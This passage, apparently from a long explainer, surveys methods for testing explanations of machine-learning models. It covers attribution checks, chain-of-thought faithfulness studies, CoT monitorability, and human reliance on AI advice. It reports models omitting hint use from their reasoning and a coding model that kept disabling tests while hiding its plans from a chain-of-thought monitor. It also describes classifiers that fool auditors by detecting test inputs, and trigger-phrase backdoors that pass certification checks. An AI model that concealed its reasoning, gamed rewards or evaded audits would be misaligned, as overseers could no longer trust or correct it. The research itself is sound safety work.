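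These scores also depend on how the model combines its evidence. In the either-sign example, removing only the top-ranked sign changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0, the score of a useless attribution, while sufficiency is also 0, which is a perfect score. For the detector that needs both signs, comprehensiveness is good and sufficiency is poor. Blanking out a tenth of an image's pixels also produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. The test also favours attribution methods that remove features in the same way as the test does.

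Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different test in 2018. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the attribution changed. An attribution that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, known for its crisp pictures, hardly changed. It behaved much like an edge detector, and people find its pictures convincing because they show the outlines of objects.

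Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, because uninformative attributions can easily score well on it, as Binder and colleagues showed in 2023. They also found that a faithful attribution may rightly change only partly when layers are randomised, because strongly active units in earlier layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output.

Engineers can also plant a rule so that they know which explanation to expect. Delaunay gave language models routine medical notes, together with a rule that any note containing certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", must count as an emergency. Without the rule, the models gave an emergency less than a 2% chance, so a correct attribution should point to the code word. The 86 cases include rules in which either of two words is enough, rules that need both, and decoy words that the instructions mention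 but that have no effect. A planted rule is much cleaner than anything a network learns from data, so a method that finds "velvet" may still fail on the vague mixture of cues that makes a real note look urgent. The test will also mark a faithful attribution wrong if the model doesn't follow the planted rule.

Schuster and Boge warn that explanation methods can agree and still all be wrong in the same way, so they first ask that each method give consistent explanations for closely related cases. In the either-sign example, leave-one-out and a narrowly focused LIME would both wrongly indicate that neither sign mattered.

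### Testing a chain of thought

Barez and colleagues say that in a faithful chain of thought, each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend only on the stated reasons, and no critical factor can be left out. They also ask for sound logic, though less strictly, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and it labelled 21.7% as relying on the chain as a true account of the model's reasoning.

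Researchers usually test a chain of thought by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

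Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer and changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters hardly predicted the rate. The kind of hint made a large difference:

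| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Sixth in both studies was a visual pattern, which changed too few answers in Young's experiment to be included here.

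DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in the earlier one. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the same 10,276 cases scored 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6% depending on which program classified them. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and how disclosure was defined.

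Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Hiding the chain of thought protects secrets, as described in the previous section, but it also hides most of these acknowledgements from readers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes a chain incomplete, not necessarily unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation omits something. They took chains from small models that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so those chains had influenced the answer. This doesn't show that the chains were true accounts, because a chain of invented steps ending in "so the answer is C" could also influence the answer.

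They also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the hint was close to 90%, which they take as evidence that single chains are often just incomplete. But 16 independent chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a user normally reads only one chain. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

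Ordinary questions can reveal unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions, such as a model answering "yes" both to whether X is larger than Y and to whether Y is larger than X, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) altered ordinary prompts and found chains of thought that omitted important parts of the decision.

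*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a chain of thought is more likely to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after the answer is settled. In the earlier problem about Darrell's and Allen's ages, the second half of the chain didn't change the answer, though it may look like reasoning.

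Newer models still leave things out of their chains of thought, particularly when information reaches them indirectly. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one case, a model discusses a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and also receives signs of the user's politics. The signs appear either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

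All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, so a missing record does not necessarily mean that the model concealed the preference's influence.

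Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it ranked them correctly 71% to 73% of the time. Access to the chain of thought improved this by only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

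If explanations produced after the fact are unreliable, engineers could instead use models that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that they should do so for all high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also disputed the claim that readable models are less accurate when the data are tables of meaningful features. When many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

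Her best-known example uses three rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use.

Critics question both how readable simple models are and how much readability matters. Zachary Lipton pointed out in 2016 that a long rule list or a weighted sum of thousands of features can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, so evidence that a system works should count for more than an explanation. But such evidence can also mislead. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a readable model of pneumonia risk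 that treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care. Test data from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, and a doctor who followed the model might have sent high-risk patients home.

On tabular data, recent evidence mostly supports Rudin. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An additive model fits one curve to each feature and adds up the curves' values, so a person can inspect every curve. But an accuracy gap may be opening again as opaque models improve. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that TabPFN, a large pretrained network, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

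Images and text are harder because a single pixel or word means little by itself. One compromise is a concept bottleneck, in which an opaque network first scores concepts that people recognise and a simple formula then combines the scores. Koh and colleagues (2020) showed that such models could compete with ordinary ones at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. A version by Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) classified 72% of images correctly on the much broader ImageNet collection, compared with 76% for an ordinary network. A text version by Sun and colleagues (2025) roughly matched ordinary language models at classifying text, a much narrower task than writing it.

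A concept bottleneck makes only the last step readable, where a formula turns concept scores into a decision. An obstacle detector with a bottleneck might report "legs: 0.9, wheels: 0.1" and brake because the formula weights legs heavily. An engineer could check the formula in a minute, but would still need an attribution to find out what the network took for legs. The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest. If the network learns to raise "legs" slightly whenever the road is wet, the formula can use that signal, and the engineer will read it as evidence of a pedestrian.

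## How explanations, robustness and confidence affect one another

A concept bottleneck makes a network more readable by changing its design. Adversarial training, which engineers use to make image classifiers resist attacks, can also make them more readable. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as a picture. For ordinary networks, the picture looked like noise. For adversarially trained networks, it followed edges and other parts of the object that matter to a person, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling the values.

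### Why robust image classifiers are easier to read

The earlier artificial problem, with one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones centred 0.03 on the correct side of zero, suggests one reason. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker who can move every feature by up to *ε* can worsen the score by

*ε* · Σ |*w*ᵢ|

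With *ε* = 0.06, a weight of 1 on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the average score but lets the attacker subtract 0.06, so adversarial training drives that weight to zero. The same weight on the strong feature adds 0.90 and also lets the attacker subtract 0.06, so the strong feature stays. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. An ordinary classifier's gradient is therefore spread over thousands of features that mean little individually, while the robust classifier's gradient is nonzero only for the strong feature.

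Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while the robust one ignored them. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) examines the same pattern in neural networks.

Etmann and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a geometric reason. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the distance from an image *x* to the nearest input with a different label is

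|*w* · *x*| / ‖*w*‖ = ‖*x*‖ · |cos(angle between *w* and *x*)|

If an image has length 10, a cosine of 0.1 between the image and the gradient puts the boundary at a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0.5 puts it at 5. For images of a given length, more robustness requires a gradient that looks more like the image. In a neural network the gradient differs from image to image, and the relationship is only approximate.

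An explanation can resemble the image without being faithful to the network, as with guided backpropagation. But here both pictures were made with the same method, the plain gradient, so the difference comes from what the networks learned.

Tsipras and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent with perturbations up to 50 times as large as those allowed in training. Against ordinary networks, this produced noisy copies of the original image. Against robust networks, it often made the image look like another class, which could help a doctor who wants to know what would have changed a diagnosis. Bartoldson and colleagues later found the same effect to be a problem, because attacked images of horses no longer looked like horses. Most of this evidence consists of pictures that people judge by eye, and Tsipras and colleagues call their gradient experiments exploratory.

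The benefit may not extend to text. People ignore a tiny change in every pixel, so a network that learns to ignore it becomes a little more like human vision. But deleting "not" from a medical note of several hundred words can reverse its meaning, so a model that learned to ignore all one-word changes would be worse at reading. Cresswell cites evidence that robust features outside images don't match patterns people perceive, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful.

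### Changing the explanation but not the decision

In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image can rearrange its attribution while the classifier keeps its answer. An invented score for the obstacle detector shows how this is possible. Let *a* measure the brake lights and *b* the moving shape:

score = *a* + 0.01 · sin(1000 · *b*)

The gradient for *a* is always 1, and the gradient for *b* is 10 · cos(1000 · *b*). When *b* is zero, the moving shape (*b*) appears to matter ten times as much as the brake lights (*a*). If *b* rises by 0.00157, the score changes by only 0.01, but the gradient for *b* drops to almost zero. This happens because the score rises and falls rapidly as *b* changes, by amounts too small to affect the decision, and these steep changes can dominate the gradient.

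An attacker could use this to make a doctor distrust a correct diagnosis, by shifting the highlighted region of an X-ray away from the tumour. One defence is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. In the example, averaging over noise in *b* with a standard deviation of 0.01 cancels the ripples almost exactly, leaving about 1 for the brake lights and 0 for the shape. These values are fair, because *b* can never move the score by more than 0.01 in either direction. But averaging takes many passes through the network and describes a smoothed version of the detector. Adversarial training may also help. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) links the readable gradients of robust networks to smoother decision boundaries.

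### Models that behave differently under examination

The operator of a model can deceive an explanation method without touching any input. LIME and the usual software for Shapley values run the model on altered copies of a record, and many of these copies are unlike any real one. A copy might combine an age of 19 with 30 years in the same job. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier with three parts:

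1. A detector separates real records from the altered copies that explanation methods generate.
2. A biased rule, based on race for example, decides every record that looks real.
3. A harmless rule decides every record that looks altered.

Real applicants are judged by the biased rule, but LIME's explanation is based mostly on outputs from the harmless one. If the detector catches 95% of the altered copies, only one in twenty of the outputs LIME collects comes from the biased rule.

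An auditor can make the disguise harder to maintain by filling in the features that the attribution method treats as absent with values that plausibly fit the rest of the record. The auditor can also test the system without attribution, by changing only the applicant's race in real applications and comparing the decisions. Neither test is certain to work, since an operator who knows the test can train the detector on it, but realistic test records are much harder for the detector to distinguish from real ones.

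### What explanations give away

An honest explanation can reveal more than the operator intended. Take the lender's model that adds two points for a steady job and subtracts three for a missed payment, and suppose it turns the score into a probability of approval with the softmax formula. An applicant with a steady job and no missed payments has a score of 2 and a probability *p* of 0.88. The gradient of the probability is

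*p* · (1 − *p*) · *w*

where *w* is the list of weights. Here *p* · (1 − *p*) is 0.105, so the lender would report a gradient of 0.210 for the job and −0.315 for the missed payment. Dividing by 0.105 gives 2 and −3, the entire secret model. With 1,000 features, one gradient would still be enough, while somebody who saw only probabilities would need 1,001 applications to solve for the weights and the constant.

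In 2019, Milli and colleagues extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer. The number of gradients their method needs depends on the number of hidden units but not the number of input features.

Copying a model steals the owner's work and also makes the model less robust to attack, because an attacker can search the copy for harmful inputs without being noticed. In a similar way, Galil and El-Yaniv used ten networks similar to their target to attack it without seeing its gradients. If a service displays input gradients, the attacker doesn't even need a copy, because projected gradient descent requires little beyond those gradients.

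Explanations can also leak training data. The simple model LIME fits around a record may differ depending on whether the record was in the training set, and Cresswell cites attacks that use this difference to find out whose data a company holds. Adding random noise to explanations protects people's records, but then a loan applicant gets a different explanation on each request. A lender could instead give only the three main reasons for a refusal, which reveals less but gives an auditor less to check.

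### Certifying predictions does not certify explanations

Before deployment, engineers usually test accuracy, calibration and the coverage of prediction sets. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a good model and a compromised one can get identical results on all such tests.

Suppose two obstacle detectors are identical except that one gives a large weight to a painted pattern that never appears in the test data. Both give the same output for every test reading, so no statistic computed from those outputs can distinguish them. Their outputs differ only when the pattern appears, such as when somebody paints it on a trailer. In a simulation with a planted weight of 8 on a feature that was inactive in the test data, the two models' test predictions matched exactly. Once the feature became active, the model without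 the planted weight was right 82% of the time, and the model with it was right 41% of the time.

The proposed remedy is to compare the model's overall attribution profile, a list of how much each feature counts, with a trusted reference profile. The drift between them is

*S* = 1 − cos(angle between the two profiles)

If the reference weights are 3 and 4 and the compromised detector adds a weight of 12 for the pattern, the cosine is 5/13 and *S* is 0.62. The researchers accept a drift of up to 0.20 and coverage of at least 88%.

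They tried both checks on 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A linear model trained on messages from January 2026 used the text of each message to predict whether people would forward it heavily.

| Condition | Coverage | Drift *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages from May | 82% | Little change |
| Only 300 training messages | 91% | 0.33 |
| 70% of the weights removed | 88% | 0.26 |
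| Poisoned training messages | 90% | 0.18 |

The first condition fails only the coverage check, and the second and third fail only the drift check, so neither check can replace the other. An explanation can still be correct when drift is high. Attributions for a linear model are exact, so in the second and third conditions they correctly describe a model that has changed.

In the last row, an attacker added a rare phrase to heavily forwarded training messages and then to other messages after deployment. The share of the attacker's messages that the model wrongly predicted would spread rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on validation data improved from 73% to 89% because the planted phrase made the task easier. Drift rose with the strength of the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the limit of 0.20, so an engineer who applied the published thresholds would have approved the poisoned model.

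The explanation check did worse on a language model. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase while adapting Qwen2.5-1.5B to the same task. When 20% of one class contained the phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and coverage stayed between 88% and 90%. The attribution profile didn't expose the trigger either, because it was built from clean messages without the phrase, and Integrated Gradients can assign importance only to words in the message. In the linear model, engineers can read a word's weight even if no test message contains that word. The check therefore works best on models that are already readable. The researchers call the language-model test a boundary case and ran it only once for each strength of attack.

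The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only outputs on data like the test data, so an engineer who happened to test a reading with the painted pattern would notice the difference from the outputs alone. But it is hard to know which of countless patterns to try. For models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface, Shakhovska and colleagues recommend audits with access to the model's internals, at the developer's site or in a secure facility.

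### How poor calibration distorts attributions

Shapley values and LIME depend on a model's probabilities for masked inputs, which are unlike its training data. The model's confidence can be badly wrong on these inputs even when it is reliable on complete ones.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, derive what this does to estimates of how useful a group of features is to a model. They measure usefulness by how much the average loss falls when the model sees those features instead of a fully masked input:

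usefulness = baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error

The baseline bias is the difference between the model's output for a fully masked input and the true label frequencies. The second term is the information the model's output gives about the label when all features except those are masked. A feature can therefore look unimportant merely because the model is poorly calibrated when the others are masked.

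Calibration can reverse the order of two features' Shapley values. Suppose an obstacle detector uses brake lights, a moving shape and a shadow. It gives an obstacle a probability of 90% from the brake lights alone and 60% from the shape alone. With the shadow added, these become 70% and 90%. With three features, the difference between two Shapley values is the average of these two comparisons, so the brake lights' value is higher by (30 − 20)/2, or 5 points. Suppose also that the detector is overconfident whenever two features are masked, and that a temperature of 2.5 corrects this. The probabilities from the brake lights alone and the shape alone become 71% and 54%, while the other two stay the same. The brake lights' Shapley value is then almost 2 points lower than the shape's.

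ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, fits a separate temperature for each level of masking, such as 10% to 20% of the pixels. For ImageNet classifiers, with masked pixels set to zero, they measured calibration error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence and recorded the worst level:

| Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
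| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |

A single temperature, fitted on complete images, made ViT worse. ReCalX needed only 200 labelled examples, each masked in ten ways per level.

The attributions also became more stable under slight changes to the inputs. For DenseNet121, the average change in KernelSHAP's values fell from 1.47 to 1.13. These changes weren't attacks designed to manipulate the explanation, so the result provides little evidence about Ghorbani's problem. In another test, the researchers removed the three highest-ranked features from an electricity-price dataset and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. This shows that the removed features carried useful information, but the retrained model may not use features in the same way as the model being explained.

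An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared attributions with the parts of an image that people consider important. For DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.24. The higher correlation makes the attributions more plausible, but if a classifier relies on the background, an accurate attribution should differ from what people consider important.

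Both papers also prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but it is too loose to be useful, so the case for recalibration rests on the experiments. At 95% probability, the limit allows an average squared error of 4.9 even with perfect calibration. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error can't exceed 4.

### When to withhold an explanation

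Confidence can also help engineers decide which explanation to give, if any. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate uncertainty due to a lack of similar training data from uncertainty due to overlapping classes. When the model lacks data, they report that instead of an explanation. When classes overlap, they show the nearest training example with a different label. Otherwise they show Shapley values.

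They tested this on ten small tabular datasets, measuring class overlap with an uncertainty score based on nearby training examples. Shapley values tended to be less stable where classes overlapped. After they set aside the 30% of cases with the least support in the training data, the rank correlation between overlap and instability ranged from −0.05 to 0.68. The nearest example with a different label was also closer where classes overlapped, with correlations between overlap and distance from −0.45 to −0.89. This second result is partly automatic, because the overlap measure is itself based on nearby examples with different labels.

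Cresswell points out that prediction sets are harder to explain than single answers. If a detector returns "pedestrian or cyclist", an engineer needs to know why it couldn't rule out either, and evidence for one label may be evidence against the other.

### Rewarding acceptable reasoning

Developers can train a reasoning model's explanations directly by rewarding chains of thought that look acceptable. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests, and it can cheat by disabling the tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time and earn 0.4 points on average, while cheating earns 1. The developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and deducts 1 point for any plan to cheat. Open cheating now earns nothing, so honest attempts score higher on average. But cheating without writing down the plan still earns 1 point, and once the model happens to try it, training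 will reinforce it.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied cheating by a reasoning model trained on coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more of it the model continued to cheat and stopped revealing its intentions in the chain of thought. A penalty on reasoning can thus change the text without changing the behaviour, unlike adversarial training, which makes a classifier's gradients more readable by changing how it decides.

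Baker and colleagues therefore advise against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if that means less immediate improvement in behaviour. An unpenalised chain may contain material that a developer doesn't want to publish, so the developer may have to hide it from users to keep it informative for monitors.

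## The time that explanations take, and what people do with them

A computer needs time to produce an explanation, and a person needs time to read it and decide what to do. The obstacle detector has 80 milliseconds to spare after each pass through its network, so computing an explanation can take too long even before anyone reads it.

### Attributions within the deadline

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) compared a method that estimates Shapley values in a single pass with several that use sampling. On tables with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs per decision to match the single-pass method's accuracy, and the fastest sampling method needed 200 to 500. At 20 milliseconds a run, 200 successive runs would take the obstacle detector 4 seconds, in which the vehicle would travel 80 metres. Using fewer samples saves time but makes the explanation less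 stable. Cresswell cites evidence that LIME's ranking of features can change considerably with the number of altered copies and the random noise used to make them.

FastSHAP moves the work to training. Engineers train a second network, the explainer, to take an input and output its attribution directly. Calculating correct Shapley values for the explainer to learn from would take far too long, so its training loss uses a property of those values instead. For a random input and a random set *S* of features, the loss is

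[ *v*(*S*) − *v*(∅) − Σ *φ*ᵢ over the features in *S* ]²

Here *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present, *v*(∅) is its output when none are, and *φ*ᵢ is the explainer's value for feature *i*. If engineers draw the sets with the right frequencies and make the values add up to the total change in output, the Shapley values minimize the average loss.

The earlier detector outputs 1 whenever it sees brake lights or a moving shape. If the explainer gives each sign ½, it is off by ½ for each sign alone, and the squared errors add up to 0.5. If it gives the brake lights 1 and the shape 0, the errors are 0 and 1, and their squares add up to 1. Training therefore pushes the explainer towards the correct answer, ½ each, without using that answer as a training target.

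Jethani and colleagues also timed how long it took to explain 1,000 photographs on one graphics processor. In the table below, GradCAM combines the activations of a late layer with their gradients, and DeepSHAP, which was designed for neural networks, approximates Shapley values.

| Method | Average time per photograph |
|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 ms |
| GradCAM | 18 ms |
| Integrated Gradients | 55 ms |
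| DeepSHAP | 0.36 s |
| KernelSHAP | 65 s |

Training FastSHAP took almost two and a half hours, about as long as KernelSHAP takes to explain 135 photographs. FastSHAP, the faster method, didn't give worse explanations. When the researchers removed the regions each method ranked highest, the classifier's accuracy fell fastest with FastSHAP's ranking, closely followed by GradCAM's. A variant of KernelSHAP that took about 35 seconds per photograph did slightly better in the reverse test, which kept only the top regions. Most of KernelSHAP's delay therefore came from starting from scratch for every input.

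The explainer is also an opaque network, and it will probably do worst on inputs unlike its training data, which are often the ones an engineer most wants explained. Fast Shapley values have the same limits as slow ones, so they don't show whether the vehicle would have braked without the brake lights. Engineers could test that in 20 milliseconds by masking the lights and running the detector again, with the usual doubts about how to mask them. They have time for four such tests per reading if they choose them in advance.

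### Reasoning that a monitor can check

A language model's written reasoning takes time because the model produces it token by token. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines how much easier longer reasoning makes it to check a model. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations of three types:

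- Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the answer changed.
- Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as a program that cheats.

Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor with access to the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. However, monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

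OpenAI then trained a series of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of 100, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one at low effort, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI had expected larger models to be harder to monitor at equal capability, because they compute more per token and can do more of their work in internal activations that never appear as text.

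The small model's longer reasoning takes more computation overall. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax", and also uses the term for the small loss of capability that may come with switching to the small model. The amount of extra computation depends on how many more tokens the small model needs. Suppose a large model answers after 500 tokens, and a model a tenth of its size needs 10,000. Computation per token is roughly proportional to size, so the small model uses about twice as much in total. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the small one 200, the user waits 50 seconds instead of 10. OpenAI did not include waiting time in its comparison. It also trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier.

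Asking a model about its answer afterwards uses fewer resources, because operators can limit the questions to suspicious cases. In preliminary tests, OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the conversation and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had done anything "sketchy". This made the models easier to monitor, especially when their original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the new answer and not the new chain of thought. OpenAI has since released data and code for the evaluations and added results to its published safety reports for o3 and several GPT-5 models.

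A chain of thought that a program can check may still be too long for a person to check. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well on difficult problems, but the ratings don't measure how long a person would need to follow the reasoning. A chain of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words, which take half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

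### Explanations that persuade

Even short explanations may not help people notice bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a flaw in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that affected earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. The system in those experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often raised their accuracy. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with advice, but the system alone managed 87%, so leaving the people out would have given the best results.

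Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some got no advice, some got the system's answer with a calibrated confidence score, and others got the answer, the score and an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted influential words for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

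On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. When people saw the system's advice and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%, which is not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

Explaining the system's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the answer was right and lower their accuracy when it was wrong, but the averages hide these opposite effects. If a system is right 84% of the time, a loss of about 5 percentage points on its wrong answers cancels a gain of 1 point on its right ones. Book reviews were an exception, where the explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the system was wrong. Most people could recognise those errors without help, and may have learned to ignore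 the advice.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. After rejecting the system's answer, they still had to find the right one themselves.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found a similar obstacle when people used confidence scores. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions and, after each one, could keep their own answer or use the system's. Participants who saw no confidence score chose the system's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. When the score was shown, they chose the system's answer more often if its confidence was above 80%.

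This more selective trust didn't make their final answers more accurate. The system was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and people were also less accurate on the cases where the system had low confidence, so rejecting its answer didn't help. A confidence score is more useful when the person has knowledge that the system lacks, such as a doctor who can examine the patient.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of Shapley values. People used the system's answer about equally often at all levels of confidence, as they had with no extra information. The difference from the group shown confidence scores was statistically significant, but only nine people saw the charts, so this is weak evidence that such charts never help.

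Experiments with language models suggest that fluent text has a similar effect. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues found in the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. A longer explanation can therefore make a reader less likely to notice a model's errors, even though longer reasoning can help a monitor catch them.

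### Making people think first

If people accept advice too readily, a designer can make them work on the problem before showing them the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated system identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, click a button, or wait 30 seconds.

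The table gives the share of meals for which participants found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

| Design | All meals | Meals with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Thinking first | 57% | 27% |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to think first. But people with no advice did best on these meals, and thinking first undid less than half of the harm. Thinking first also hardly changed accuracy over all meals. We can infer from the figures that when the advice was right, accuracy was roughly 72% for people who saw it immediately and 67% for those who had to think first, so thinking first also made people reject some good advice.

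A forced delay is also a poor fit for urgent decisions. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured both accuracy and time. Participants used lists of rules to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1 point, a suitable but inferior medicine scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. A simulated AI system recommended medicines that scored 0.70 on average and gave a short reason for each recommendation.

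In the first experiment, 159 people each worked both with and without timers on the screen. After working under time pressure, people kept up the faster pace even when the timers disappeared, so the two conditions were hard to compare. In the second experiment, 316 people were therefore assigned to work for 20 minutes either with timers or without them. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

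| Advice | Timers | Score | Time per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| Before deciding | No | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
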